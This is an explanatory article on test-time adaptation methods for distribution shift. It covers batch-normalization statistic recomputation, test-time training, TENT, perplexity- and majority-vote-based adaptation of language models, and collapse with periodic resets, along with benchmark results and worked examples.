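# Test-time adaptation as a mitigation for distributional shift

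## Adapting to unlabeled data by recomputing normalization statistics

Test-time adaptation (TTA) is a group of machine-learning methods that change a trained model while it is in use, using only the unlabeled inputs it receives. They aim to limit the damage from distribution shift, a difference between a model's training data and the data it receives in use. Most research is on image classifiers. The simplest method keeps every learned weight unchanged and replaces only the averages the network uses to rescale its internal signals.

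*Continual Test-Time Adaptation in Computer Vision* (Maharana, Mishra et al., 2026) illustrates covariate shift with a model trained in clear weather and deployed in fog. In images from a car's camera, fog lowers contrast and turns colors gray, but a pedestrian should still be labeled a pedestrian. The distribution of inputs, p(x), differs between training and use, while p(y|x), the probability of each label y given an input x, stays the same. Under concept shift, p(y|x) itself changes. For example, road-surface features that indicated "safe" in dry weather indicate "unsafe" in wet weather. Most TTA research deals with covariate shift.

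In the fog, the car has its model and a stream of pictures with nobody to label them, which rules out ordinary fine-tuning because that needs labeled examples. Domain adaptation doesn't need labels for the new data, but it trains on the labeled source data and the unlabeled new data together, then freezes the model. It therefore requires foggy pictures before deployment and access to the original training set, which privacy rules or limited bandwidth may prevent. TTA starts later, from the source model, which is the trained model before any adaptation. The unchanged source model is also the baseline that adaptation must beat.

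Episodic adaptation methods reset to the source model after each input or task, while online methods carry their changes forward. This lets online methods accumulate evidence about a persistent shift, such as fog that lasts all morning, but they can also accumulate errors.

### Corruption benchmarks

Researchers cannot control the severity of natural fog, so they simulate it. In *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019) applied 15 artificial corruptions, each at five severities, to the validation images of ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. The resulting test set, ImageNet-C, has 75 test conditions. The corruptions include three kinds of noise, four kinds of blur, four imitations of weather or light (snow, frost, fog and brightness), and four digital corruptions, such as pixelation and JPEG compression.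 CIFAR-10-C is the equivalent test set for CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten classes.

The usual score on ImageNet-C is the mean corruption error (mCE), where lower is better. For each of the 15 corruptions, one adds up a model's error rates over the five severities and divides by the same sum for AlexNet, an image network from 2012. The mCE is the average of these ratios, as a percentage, so AlexNet scores 100 and a worse model can score higher. Dividing by AlexNet's errors adjusts for some corruptions being harder than others, since AlexNet misclassifies about 56% of the brightened images but 92% of those with impulse noise. ResNet-50, a standard 50-layer network, has an mCE of 76.7 when trained only on clean images.

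### Batch normalization and its stored averages

Each layer of a convolutional image network produces many channels. A channel is a grid of numbers, called activations, that records how strongly some pattern appears at each position in the picture. Batch normalization rescales every channel separately:

output = γ · (x − μ) / σ + β

Here x is an activation, μ and σ are the channel's mean and standard deviation, and γ and β are a learned scale and shift. During training, the network computes μ and σ over all images and positions in the current batch. After training, it uses running averages from the training set instead, so that its prediction for one image does not depend on the others in the batch.

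Those stored averages come from clear-weather images. Fog weakens edges, so a channel that responds to edges puts out smaller numbers, and normalizing with the old mean and standard deviation no longer centers them. The next layer then receives values outside the range its weights were trained on, and the mismatch compounds from layer to layer. Nado, Padhy and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Prediction-Time Batch Normalization for Robustness under Covariate Shift*, plotted activations inside a small network and saw this happen on corrupted CIFAR-10 images. Recomputing the statistics from the corrupted images brought the activations back into the training range, but correcting only the last normalization layer made the model worse.

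Earlier work on domain adaptation had already recomputed the statistics on new data, under the name AdaBN. Schneider, Rusak and colleagues (2020), in *Improving robustness against common corruptions by covariate shift adaptation*, brought the idea to corruption benchmarks and added a way to cope with small samples. They mix the stored source statistics (μₛ, σₛ²) with those of n test images (μₜ, σₜ²):

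mixed mean = N/(N+n) · μₛ + n/(N+n) · μₜ

mixed variance = N/(N+n) · σₛ² + n/(N+n) · σₜ²

The number N sets how much weight the training statistics get, as if the training data had contributed N images to the batch. When N = 0, the model normalizes using only the test batch's statistics, and as N approaches infinity, it approaches the original source model.

Suppose a channel has mean 0 and variance 1 on the source data, and fog moves the mean to 2 and the variance to 4. With N = 16 and n = 8, the source statistics get two thirds of the weight, so the mixed mean is 0.67 and the mixed variance is 2. An activation of 4 normalizes to 4 with the source statistics, which is four standard deviations above the mean. It normalizes to (4 − 0.67)/√2 = 2.36 with the mixed statistics and to (4 − 2)/2 = 1 with the test statistics alone.

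Why not always use the test statistics alone? Because eight images give only a rough estimate of them. In a simplified model of one channel, which treats the test activations as independent draws from a normal distribution, the expected squared error of the mixed mean is

(N/(N+n))² · (μₜ − μₛ)² + n · σₜ²/(N+n)²

The first term is the error from relying on outdated statistics, and the second is the error from using a small sample. In the example, these are 1.78 and 0.06, while the total error for N = 0 is 0.5. With a shift this large, dropping the source statistics therefore gives a lower error even with only eight samples. If the mean had moved by only 0.5, mixing would have given the lower error, 0.17 compared with 0.5. The best N therefore depends on the size of the shift, which nobody knows in advance.

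### Gains on corrupted images

Schneider and colleagues adapted existing models without retraining them. They split the 50,000 images of each ImageNet-C condition into batches of n, recomputed the normalization statistics on each batch, and then classified that same batch. With all 50,000 images as one batch, ResNet-50's mean corruption error (mCE) fell from 76.7 to 62.2, and its accuracy rose from 39.2% to 50.7%. All 25 architectures they tested from a standard model library improved, often by about 10 points. Models already trained to resist corruptions also improved, including the best ResNet-50 of the time, whose mCE fell from 53.6 to 45.4.

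Few images are enough, provided that N suits the batch size. These are some of their mCE figures for ResNet-50, whose unadapted score is 76.7:

| Test images per batch (n) | N = 1 | N = 16 | N = 128 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 117.8 | 71.4 | 75.4 |
| 8 | 71.6 | 65.6 | 69.4 |
| 32 | 64.5 | 63.4 | 63.2 |
| 512 | 62.4 | 62.3 | 61.9 |

Adapting to a single image lowers the score to 71.4 if the source statistics keep most of the weight, but makes the model perform very badly if they don't. With 32 or more images, the choice of N has little effect.

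Two other groups found similar results in 2020. In *Revisiting Batch Normalization for Improving Corruption Robustness*, Benz, Zhang and colleagues (2020) re-estimated the statistics from 32 random images per condition, which raised ResNet-50's accuracy on ImageNet-C from 39.2% to 48.7%. They argue that a car could realistically collect such a sample, since the weather rarely changes from one minute to the next. Nado and colleagues used no source statistics and reached an mCE of 60.28 with their own ResNet-50. They found that increasing the batch size beyond about 100 helped little.

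Their main interest was calibration, the match between a model's confidence and its accuracy. A well-calibrated classifier is right on about 80% of the pictures it labels with 80% confidence. Under distribution shift, networks tend to be wrong and confident at once, which for a car is worse than being wrong and unsure. Recomputed statistics improved calibration on both corruption benchmarks and slowed its decline on altered advertising data as the shift grew. *Limitations of Post-Hoc Feature Alignment for Robustness* (Burns and Steinhardt, 2021) later reported that they reduced the average gap between confidence and accuracy on ImageNet-C from 12.0 to 5.2 points.

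The drawback is that each prediction depends on the rest of the batch, including any image an attacker has added. Nado and colleagues removed most of this dependence by computing the statistics once, on the first batch of a given corruption, and reusing them for all later batches, with only marginally worse results. This works as long as the corruption stays the same.

The gains have held up but are very uneven. Guha Majumdar and Saha (2026), in *When Test-Time Adaptation Helps, Harms, or Becomes Inactive*, reran the method on all 75 conditions of CIFAR-10-C in batches of 200. Accuracy rose by 12.17 points on average, with gains of 25.9 points on noise but only 4.6 on weather corruptions. It rose from 86.9% to 90.4% at the lowest severity and from 56.5% to 79.6% at the highest. The method lowered accuracy in seven conditions, all mild changes of brightness, contrast, focus or fog on which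 the source model was already right at least 90% of the time. TENT, which starts from the same recomputed statistics and then also adjusts some weights, lowered accuracy in six conditions.

Later variants mostly try to improve the mix of source and test statistics. According to *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (2026), α-BN uses one fixed ratio of source to test statistics, while TTN learns a separate ratio for each channel based on its sensitivity to shifts. The survey concludes that methods of this kind need little compute but are reliable only when the test statistics are representative and the stream of inputs is fairly stable. Small batches are also a problem outside the benchmarks. *Adversarial Batch Representation Augmentation for Batch Correction in High-Content Cellular Screening* (2026) reports erratic and degraded results from small batches on microscope images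 of cells, where the shift comes from differences between laboratory runs.

### Shifts that a new mean and variance cannot undo

The 2020 experiments also include clear failures. Schneider and colleagues recomputed the statistics on ImageNet-A, a set of unaltered photographs chosen because a ResNet-50 misclassified them, and the error rate stayed above 99%. When they shuffled all the corruptions and severities of ImageNet-C together, so that every batch held a mixture, recomputing the statistics reduced error only from 61.1% to 60.9%. Nado and colleagues found that recomputed statistics still gave better calibration than stored ones with up to 19 corruptions mixed together. However, calibration can improve without accuracy improving, and they too found the method sensitive to mixing.

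ImageNet-v2 is a new collection of photographs gathered in the same way as ImageNet. Using recomputed normalization statistics instead of stored ones lowered ResNet-50's accuracy on it from 62.0% to 58.3%, but improved calibration.

Burns and Steinhardt found that recomputing the statistics exactly reverses a shift when it turns every activation x in a channel into a·x + b, with the same a and b for all images and all positions. In the one-channel example, a = 2 and b = 2, so the fog turned an activation of 1 into 4, and the test statistics return it to 1. Real corruptions may not act like this inside a network, but some come close. If green had been a sign of a frog and a tint makes every picture greener, only a very green picture should still count as evidence, and subtracting the new, higher mean has that effect. If blur weakens every edge, dividing by the smaller standard deviation amplifies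 the remaining edge signal.

The condition fails when a batch mixes different corruptions, because a and b then vary from image to image and a single mean and variance cannot undo them all. It also fails when a batch contains only a few of the classes, because the batch's mean and variance then reflect those classes as well as the weather.

The condition can also fail within a single image. Burns and Steinhardt added a black border to CIFAR-10 images, leaving a quarter of the area visible. The source model still classified 65.0% correctly, but recomputing the statistics reduced this to 52.5%. The border lowers the channel's mean, so the correction raises every activation, including those at the center, where nothing had changed. In their two-pixel example, the first pixel averages 2 for one class and 6 for the other, and the classifier's threshold is 4. The second pixel carries no information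 and averages 4. Setting the second pixel to 0 doesn't affect the classifier's accuracy, but it lowers the overall mean from 4 to 2. Restoring the mean moves the lower class's average from 2 to 4, exactly the threshold, so the classifier gets half of that class wrong.

The method fails on ImageNet-A for a different reason. Schneider and colleagues infer from the gains on ImageNet-C that corruption only shifts and rescales the features the network relies on. On ImageNet-A the features themselves are the problem, and rescaling them does not produce better ones. Burns and Steinhardt similarly argue that the method helps most with changes in texture and style, which make up much of what ImageNet classifiers detect, and hardly at all with changes in what the pictures show.

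Pretraining on very large datasets removes most of the benefit of recomputing normalization statistics. Schneider and colleagues found that recomputing them improved a ResNeXt-101 trained only on ImageNet from 66.6 to 56.7 mCE. When the network was pretrained on 3.5 billion Instagram images, the score barely changed, from 51.7 to 51.6, and a larger version got worse, from 45.7 to 47.3. Nado and colleagues also found that recomputing the statistics hurt a model pretrained on 300 million images. They suggest, but did not test, that such a large dataset already contains many blurred, noisy and foggy pictures, in which case the stored statistics would cover these conditions better than one small batch can.

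### Networks without stored statistics

The method also requires batch normalization, which many current models lack. Transformers, used for today's language models and many vision models, generally use layer normalization or a close variant. Layer normalization computes the mean and variance across a layer's units separately for each input, in the same way during training and use (Ba, Kiros and Hinton, 2016, *Layer Normalization*). It stores no training-set averages, so the method has no outdated statistics to replace.

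If fog halves every activation in a layer, layer normalization cancels the change automatically, but if fog raises one feature in every picture, the error remains because layer normalization doesn't compute statistics for that feature across pictures. Schneider and colleagues saw a related pattern in ResNet-50 models with group normalization, which also works on one image at a time. These models scored 72.4 mCE, which is better than batch normalization with stored statistics (76.7) but much worse than batch normalization with recomputed ones (62.2). They interpret this to mean that the shift is still there but is spread through the weights, where it is harder to correct.

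*Adapting Without Gradients* (2026) describes CASTER, a method that corrects the features a network produces without changing the network itself. It models the shift in those features as a single scaling and displacement shared by all classes. The method can fail when the shift differs between classes or when the batch is small or unbalanced, and it cannot restore information that the features have lost.

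## Updating weights without labels, from test-time training and TENT to language models

Recomputing normalization statistics can only correct a shift that rescales and displaces each channel. Changing the network's weights allows larger corrections, but it requires a loss, a number that measures how wrong the model is. The usual loss compares predictions with labels. Without labels, the loss has to come from the inputs or the model's predictions. Adaptation lowers this substitute loss and relies on the true error falling with it.

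### Test-time training with a rotation task

*Test-Time Training with Self-Supervision for Generalization under Distribution Shifts* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2020) uses a second task, whose answers can be generated automatically, in place of labels. A program rotates a photograph by 0, 90, 180 or 270 degrees, and the network has to predict the angle. Features that help the network tell which way up a dog is should also help it recognize the dog.

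Their network is shaped like a Y. The shared early layers turn the image into features, which one branch uses to name the object and the other uses to predict the rotation. In the 26-layer network for CIFAR-10, the split comes after the second of three groups of layers. The researchers trained the whole network on labeled source images by minimizing the sum of the two losses, so that the shared layers learned features useful for both tasks. Test-time training (TTT) in this form therefore can't adapt a model that has already been trained in the ordinary way.

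When a test image arrives, the program makes a batch of randomly cropped and flipped copies, rotates them, and computes the rotation loss. It then takes a small gradient step on the shared layers to lower this loss. After ten steps, each with a fresh batch, the unchanged object branch classifies the image from the new features. The standard version is episodic and discards the update after each image, while the online version takes one step per image and keeps the change. The network uses group normalization because each batch contains copies of only one image.

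On CIFAR-10-C, the standard version always did better than the same jointly trained network without updates. The online version often gained more than 10 points over that network and never lost more than 0.2. It also beat a domain adaptation method on 13 of the 15 corruptions at the highest severity, although that method had access to the entire unlabeled test set during training.

A harder test was CIFAR-10.1, a set of 2,000 new photographs collected in the same way as CIFAR-10. People see no difference between the two sets, but classifiers make about twice as many errors on the new one. An ordinary network had an error of 17.4%, joint training with rotation lowered it to 16.7%, and TTT lowered it to 15.9%. Nearly half of the gain thus came from the extra task during training, and the remaining 0.8 points, or 16 images, came from the update at test time.

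### When the two tasks agree

A step that lowers the rotation loss may raise the object loss. Sun and colleagues proved that, for smooth convex losses, a small enough step also lowers the object loss whenever the gradients of the two losses have a positive inner product, meaning they point in broadly the same direction.

A network with one shared weight A shows why. Its main prediction is v·A·x, its auxiliary prediction is w·A·x, and each loss is half the squared error. Let A, v, w and x all equal 1, so that both predictions are 1. If the main target is 2, the main loss is ½(2 − 1)² = 0.50. With an auxiliary target of 1.5 and a step size of 0.5, one gradient step gives

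A′ = 1 + 0.5 · (1.5 − 1) = 1.25

and the main loss falls to ½(2 − 1.25)² = 0.28. Both predictions were too low, so raising A helped both. With an auxiliary target of 0.5, the same step lowers A to 0.75, and the main loss rises to 0.78. The auxiliary loss falls from 0.125 to 0.031 in both cases, so an operator without labels cannot tell the helpful update from the harmful one.

In the helpful case, a step size of 2 would bring the main loss to zero, but any step size above 4 would overshoot and leave the loss higher than it started.

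Deep networks have non-convex losses, so the researchers checked the condition by experiment. Across the 75 test sets of CIFAR-10-C, the correlation between the average inner product of the two gradients and the improvement from TTT was 0.93 for the standard version and 0.89 for the online one. This strongly supports the explanation, but the inner product can't serve as a warning signal in deployment, because computing the main gradient requires the true labels.

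Whether the condition holds depends on how well the auxiliary task suits the images. On video frames from seven classes, TTT raised accuracy from 15.5% to 21.6% for dogs and from 66.7% to 77.8% for ships, but left airplanes at 70.2%. Most of the airplane frames had black margins on two sides, so the model could identify the rotation from the margins alone. When an airplane is surrounded by sky, even a person often can't tell whether the picture has been rotated.

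Gandelsman, Sun and colleagues (2022), in *Test-Time Training with Masked Autoencoders*, replaced rotation prediction with reconstruction. Their method hides 75% of an image's patches and trains the network to fill them in. On classes that look similar from every angle, such as animals photographed from above, rotation-based TTT lowered accuracy, while reconstruction still raised it. Twenty steps of reconstruction raised average accuracy across the 15 ImageNet-C corruptions, at the highest severity, from 32.1% to 43.3%. The gain ranged from 0.8 points for brightness to 19.1 for elastic distortion.

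### TENT and entropy minimization

TENT dispenses with the second task and works on a classifier that someone else has already trained. Wang, Shelhamer and colleagues (2020), in *Tent*, used the entropy of the model's own predictions as the loss:

H = −Σ p(c) · log p(c)

Here p(c) is the probability the model gives to class c, and the sum runs over all classes. For two classes, a 50/50 prediction has an entropy of 0.69, while a 99/1 prediction has an entropy of 0.06. The researchers chose this loss because confident predictions tend to be right more often, and because stronger corruption makes predictions less confident.

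For each batch, TENT recomputes the normalization statistics and makes its predictions. It then uses the gradient of the predictions' entropy to adjust only γ and β, the scales and shifts of the normalization layers, which make up less than 1% of the model's parameters. Each update therefore affects only later batches.

The entropy gradient contains no information about which class is correct. Suppose a model gives 60% to "cat" and 40% to "dog". Its output is determined by the gap between two scores, here log(0.6/0.4) = 0.405, and the derivative of the entropy with respect to that gap is

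−0.405 · 0.6 · 0.4 = −0.097

The derivative is negative, so lowering the entropy widens the gap. One gradient step on the gap, with a learning rate of 1, changes the prediction to about 62/38. If the animal is a cat, the usual classification loss, −log of the probability given to the correct class, falls from 0.51 to 0.47. If it is a dog, the loss rises from 0.92 to 0.98. The step raises the probability of the class that the model already rates as more likely, whether or not that class is correct.

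TENT can correct mistakes because all images in a batch share the same γ and β, so an adjustment that suits most of them can also move the dog picture across the boundary. The entropy gradient with respect to the score gap is about twice as large for a 90/10 prediction as for a 60/40 one. If the more confident predictions are mostly right, they can outweigh the doubtful ones. When a single image is adapted alone, there are no other predictions to offset a mistake.

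In Wang and colleagues' ImageNet-C experiments, recomputing the statistics alone gave an average error of 49.9%, and TENT lowered it to 44.0%. The best robust-training method that used no outside images had an error of 50.2%. On CIFAR-10-C at the highest severity, error was 40.8% for the source model, 17.3% with recomputed statistics and 14.3% with TENT. Recomputing the statistics therefore accounted for 23.5 of the 26.5 points gained, and entropy minimization for the other 3. TENT went through the whole CIFAR-10-C test set before giving its final predictions, which is easier than adapting to a live stream.

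Which parameters are updated matters as much as the loss, and no single choice was best for every shift. In TENT's ablation tests, updating all of the weights never improved on the source model, and updating only the last layer helped at first but then made the model worse. But when the shift was from computer-rendered objects to real photographs, updating everything except the final classifier lowered error to 39.6%, compared with 45.6% when updating only the usual γ and β.

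Lower entropy also only weakly predicts lower loss. Across the 75 conditions of CIFAR-100-C, a 100-class version of the same benchmark, the rank correlation between the change in entropy and the change in loss was only 0.22. TENT brought no improvement on the newly collected photographs in CIFAR-10.1 and ImageNet-v2.

TENT's clearest failure in the original experiments came when it adapted a model trained on the handwritten digits of MNIST to SVHN, a set of color photographs of house numbers. The error rose from 71.3% to 79.8%, whereas adapting from SVHN to MNIST lowered it from 18.2% to 10.0% after one pass. The MNIST model was wrong on most of the house numbers, so on most images the gradient strengthened a wrong answer. A domain adaptation method with access to the labeled MNIST data reached an error of 38.7% on SVHN. TENT can also deteriorate over long streams of inputs.

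### Lowering perplexity on the prompt

A language model predicts text one token at a time, a token being a word or part of a word. Any prompt therefore supplies its own training signal, because each token is the correct answer to the question of what follows the tokens before it. Perplexity measures how well the model does at this:

perplexity = exp(−(1/T) · Σ log p(token t | earlier tokens))

where T is the number of tokens. A perplexity of 20 means that the model is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among 20 equally likely tokens.

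*Test-Time Learning for Large Language Models* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) adapts models by lowering their perplexity on the questions, without using any answers. The method, TLM, skips questions whose perplexity is below about 20 and counts the rest more heavily the higher their perplexity. It keeps the original weights fixed and trains small added matrices, a technique called low-rank adaptation (LoRA).

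Like rotation-based TTT, TLM relies on two gradients agreeing, in this case the one that makes the question more likely and the one that makes the correct answer more likely. Hu and colleagues measured these gradients on Llama 3.1 8B and found that their inner product was non-negative in 98.75% of 400 batches. But each batch averaged the gradients over 50 question-answer pairs, so the gradients for individual questions may disagree more often.

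TLM raised Llama 3 8B's score from 0.127 to 0.237 on medical questions and from 0.245 to 0.321 on geography, and its accuracy on grade-school mathematics from 76.1% to 80.7%. The paper's headline claim is a gain of at least 20% on specialized subjects, but its own results include a gain of only 16% for Llama 2 13B on finance. These figures come from adapting the model to the test questions before it answered them. When the model instead updated once every 100 questions as it answered, the medical score reached only 0.134.

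Entropy minimization did much worse in the same experiments. TENT lowered Llama 3 8B's geography score from 0.245 to 0.078 and reduced performance on most other combinations of model and task. Hu and colleagues attribute this to the fact that entropy minimization does not account for how each generated token depends on earlier ones.

The medical and geography scores measure word overlap with a reference answer, so a model can raise them by matching the expected style. *Beyond Perplexity* (2026) raises a related objection to perplexity, that a model can get better at predicting nearby text and still fail to produce the new knowledge when asked.

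Later work has adapted models to one prompt at a time, where step size becomes critical. Xu, Chen and Yin (2026), in *Unsupervised Layer-Wise Dynamic Test Time Adaptation for LLMs*, updated a model on a single prompt, generated the answer, and reset the model. With a fixed learning rate, the loss of Llama 3.3 70B on the correct answers went from 2.21 to 2.19 after one step, then rose to 5.85 after two and 11.5 after five. This is the same overshoot as in the one-weight example, but in a large model. When a small additional network chose a separate rate for each layer and step, the loss was 1.66 after one step and 1.70 after five. Although the adaptation itself uses no labels, the researchers trained that network on about 30,000 examples with correct answers for each pairing of model and dataset.

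Ouyang, Cai and Hu (2026), in *Test-Time Training with Next-Token Prediction*, update released models on the prompt to help them handle long inputs. The updates train each model to predict its own next internal state, and they raised scores on a long-context benchmark by 2.9 to 4.1 points across four models. This improves how the models use the current input, which is different from recovering accuracy lost to a distributional shift.

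### Majority votes as rewards

Mathematics problems have short final answers that a program can compare, which allows a different substitute for labels. *TTRL* (Zuo, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) introduced test-time reinforcement learning, in which the model writes 64 solutions to each problem. The program treats the most frequent final answer as correct, and this answer is called the pseudo-label. A solution earns a reward of 1 if it ends in that answer and 0 otherwise. Reinforcement learning on 32 of the solutions then makes rewarded solutions more likely. The updated model writes new solutions and the process repeats, for 10 to 80 rounds depending on the benchmark.

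The researchers adapted each model to the problems of one benchmark and then tested it on those same problems. These are some of the accuracies, in percent, before and after TTRL:

| Model | AIME 2024 | AMC | MATH-500 | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 12.9 → 40.2 | 35.6 → 68.1 | 46.7 → 83.4 | 29.1 → 27.7 |
| Qwen3-8B | 26.9 → 46.7 | 57.8 → 69.1 | 82.3 → 89.3 | 48.1 → 53.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 4.6 → 10.0 | 23.3 → 32.3 | 48.6 → 63.7 | 30.8 → 34.1 |

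AIME and AMC are mathematics competitions, MATH-500 is a set of 500 competition-style problems, and GPQA consists of graduate-level science questions. In one run on AMC, a smaller model's average accuracy ended more than 20 points above its initial majority-vote accuracy. As the model's individual solutions improve, the majority votes that provide the next rewards improve too.

TTRL improved results on AIME even though only 37% of the initial pseudo-labels were correct. Zuo and colleagues explain this by "lucky hits". Suppose the correct answer is 7, and ten solutions give 5 twice and eight other wrong numbers once each. The pseudo-label is the most common answer, 5, which is wrong, but eight of the ten solutions still correctly get a reward of 0. On AIME, 92% of the initial rewards were correct for this reason. That percentage makes the method look better than it is, because rewards can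 be mostly correct while reinforcing only a wrong answer, as in the example, where 80% are correct.

Taking more votes does not solve this. If a model answers a yes-or-no question correctly in 40% of its attempts, the majority of 9 attempts is wrong 73% of the time, and the majority of 65 about 95% of the time. *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) proves that, in general, more samples make the vote more stable but can't correct a model whose most likely answer is wrong. The 60/40 prediction under TENT has the same problem.

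The Qwen2.5 models' large gains should be discounted further. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, gave Qwen2.5-Math-7B the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, and it completed 54.6% of them word for word. Llama 3.1 8B completed 3.8%. Qwen completed none on a benchmark released after the model, which suggests that its training data included MATH-500 problems. Rewarding the model for wrong majority answers also raised its MATH-500 score, and much of the apparent improvement came from adapting to a chat format that had lowered its starting score. The smaller Llama gains are therefore better evidence that TTRL improves reasoning.

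In their 2026 rerun, Wang, Wang and colleagues applied TTRL to five models on six benchmarks, mostly mathematics, and compared each result with the unadapted model. Accuracy rose in 23 of the 30 combinations and fell in four, and training broke down in the other three. A reward for low entropy, the method closest to TENT, raised accuracy in only seven. Agreement among separate solutions was thus a much better substitute for labels than the model's confidence in each one, at least for problems with a checkable final answer.

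Both kinds of reward strengthen what the model already tends to do, according to He, Zuo and colleagues (2026) in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, a follow-up from the group behind TTRL. They found that accuracy rises and then falls as training on such rewards continues, and that the model's initial tendencies determine when the fall begins. Accuracy did not fall when they trained on small datasets, even when all of the initial majority answers were wrong, so they still recommend the approach for adapting to a limited set of test problems.

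The best method also varies with the task. In *Agentic-TTT*, Lu and Kankanhalli (2026) tested Qwen2.5-7B on 176 questions from eight domains, where the unadapted model scored 0.256 out of 1. Applying TLM to every question gave 0.260, because it raised the score on questions about long documents from 0.10 to 0.87 but did almost nothing elsewhere. Applying TTRL to every question gave 0.335, with gains in mathematics, logic games and medicine but a small loss in programming. A model trained to decide when to adapt, and by which of five methods, reached 0.510. They deliberately filled the test with questions on which some form of adaptation helps, so the gain on ordinary questions would probably be smaller.

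## When adaptation makes a model worse

Methods that update a model's weights from its own predictions can make it less accurate than it was before adaptation. *RDumb* (Press et al., 2023) calls this "collapse". Accuracy often rises at first and then falls over thousands of updates, sometimes to the level of random guessing.

### The feedback loop behind collapse

TENT lowers the entropy of a model's predictions, whether or not they are correct. On a set of pictures that is half cats and half dogs, a classifier that always gives 90% probability to the correct animal has an average entropy of 0.33. A classifier that always answers "cat" with certainty has an entropy of zero, the lowest possible value, so it is better by TENT's measure even though it is wrong about half the pictures.

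Adaptation can make a model worse by reinforcing its mistakes. Suppose fog makes some dogs look like cats. The model labels them "cat", and TENT makes it more confident in that label. Because the normalization parameters γ and β are shared across all images, the update also raises the "cat" score of other dogs. The model then mislabels some of those dogs too, so the next batch contains more wrong labels than the last.

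Stronger corruption makes these labels worse. *Neural Collapse in Test-Time Adaptation* (Chen, Du and colleagues, 2025) compared the features of ImageNet-C images with the classifier's weights for each class. ("Neural collapse" is a geometric pattern that appears late in training, not a loss of accuracy.) The features of misclassified images lay much closer to the weights of a wrong class than to those of the right one, and the gap widened as noise or snow became more severe.

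Press and colleagues reproduced collapse in a model with only two input features. One feature mostly separates the two classes, and the corruption adds strong noise mostly to the other. Giving more weight to the noisy feature produces extreme scores, and therefore confident predictions, whatever the true class. As TENT updated the model, accuracy first rose to a high level. The updates then kept increasing the weight on the noisy feature, which lowered both entropy and accuracy. With weaker noise, accuracy stayed high. An early gain in accuracy is therefore poor evidence that adaptation will remain safe.

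### Long streams and periodic resets

Earlier tests of long-term adaptation ran through the 15 ImageNet-C corruptions once, for a total of 750,000 images. Press and colleagues built streams of 7.5 million images, called Continuously Changing Corruptions (CCC). Each image has two corruptions, one fading while the other grows, as when fog turns to rain. They first measured the source model's accuracy on each combination, then chose sequences that keep it roughly constant, so that if an adapting model gets worse, the cause is not harder images.

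These are average accuracies for ResNet-50, in percent:

| Method | ImageNet-C, one pass | CCC easy | CCC medium | CCC hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source model | 18.0 | 34.1 | 17.3 | 1.5 |
| Recomputed statistics | 31.5 | 42.6 | 27.9 | 6.8 |
| TENT | 15.6 | 3.9 | 1.4 | 0.5 |
| ETA | 43.8 | 41.4 | 1.1 | 0.2 |
| EATA | 41.8 | 48.2 | 35.4 | 8.7 |
| RDumb | 46.5 | 49.3 | 38.9 | 9.6 |

ETA is a version of TENT that skips uncertain and repetitive images, and EATA adds a penalty for moving away from the source weights. ETA looked safe on the shorter sequence but collapsed on two of the three CCC levels. Recomputing the statistics never caused collapse, because it carries no learned changes from one batch to the next. EATA did not collapse in this table either, but with a vision transformer it scored below the source model, 38.5% compared with 42.0% on the medium level.

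RDumb uses ETA's updates and restores the source weights every 1,000 batches of 64 images. This works because ETA gains accuracy faster than it later loses it. On a new corruption, its accuracy peaked after about 200 batches. The researchers chose the reset interval using four other corruptions, on which accuracy was 42.1% with a reset every 125 batches, 46.7% with 1,000 and 46.4% with 2,000. The exact interval matters little between 1,000 and 2,000 batches, but finding it required labeled images.

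Another common safeguard is a "teacher", a second copy of the model that supplies pseudo-labels for the adapting "student". After each step, the teacher moves slightly toward the student:

new teacher = β · old teacher + (1 − β) · student

With the usual β of 0.999, the source weights make up 37% of the teacher after 1,000 steps and less than 1% after 5,000. The rest comes from past versions of the student, including their errors. *Rethinking the Teacher-Student Framework for Test-Time Adaptation* (Sójka, Masana and colleagues, 2026) showed that such a teacher only delays collapse. With one common loss, accuracy on ImageNet-C was 27.3% on a single pass but averaged 7.9% over 20 passes, below the source model's 18.0%. When the teacher was kept fixed at the source weights, accuracy was 28.8% on a single pass and averaged 31.3% over 20.

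### When to reset, and which layers

A full reset also discards useful adaptation. *When and Where to Reset Matters for Long-Term Test-Time Adaptation* (Lim, Hwang and Lee, 2026) objects that RDumb's accuracy drops substantially after each reset, but in its own measurements only about 40% of resets lowered accuracy. Those resets lowered it by 11.6 points on average, and the model then needed 214 batches to recover, a fifth of the time between resets. The other resets raised accuracy by 4.3 points on average, which implies an average immediate loss of about 2 points across all resets. That loss is small compared with the gain from resetting on CCC's hard level, where ETA scored 9.8% with RDumb's resets and 0.3% without them.

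An alternative, Adaptive and Selective Reset (ASR), detects when predictions concentrate on a few classes. It averages the class scores over a batch, converts the average to probabilities, and measures how concentrated they are. When concentration exceeds its running average, ASR resets the layers closest to the output, where damage from wrong labels tends to begin. It resets more layers when the excess is larger. It also pulls weights that were important for earlier conditions back toward their past values.

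ETA with ASR reached 51.2%, 41.9% and 17.1% accuracy on the three CCC levels, compared with 49.5%, 39.4% and 9.8% for RDumb. In a separate test with ROID, a stronger base method, replacing ASR's adaptive timing with a fixed interval lowered accuracy by 2.5 points on average, and resetting all layers lowered it by 2.9. ASR also outperformed RDumb when corruptions lasted for unpredictable lengths of time. On a hard stream of this kind, RDumb's fixed schedule lowered ROID's accuracy from 16.5% to 16.0%, while ASR raised it to 21.6%. ASR takes 60% more time per batch than RDumb.

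### Mild corruptions and a short stream

Adaptation can also do harm without any long-term decline. In Guha Majumdar and Saha's August 2026 study of CIFAR-10-C, EATA, TENT and recomputed statistics each lowered accuracy on a few mild corruptions. These losses were small compared with the gains elsewhere. On slightly brightened images, TENT lowered accuracy by 1.1 points and recomputed statistics lowered it by 0.8, while on the strongest impulse noise, TENT raised accuracy from 27.1% to 67.0%. Adapting is therefore likely to help on this benchmark unless most inputs are close to the training data.

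None of the three methods collapsed over 256 consecutive batches without a reset. TENT even scored higher the second time it was run on Gaussian noise, at 76.4% compared with 74.4%. But 256 batches is a very short test. The streams used by Press and colleagues have about 117,000 batches, and RDumb would not have reset within 256.

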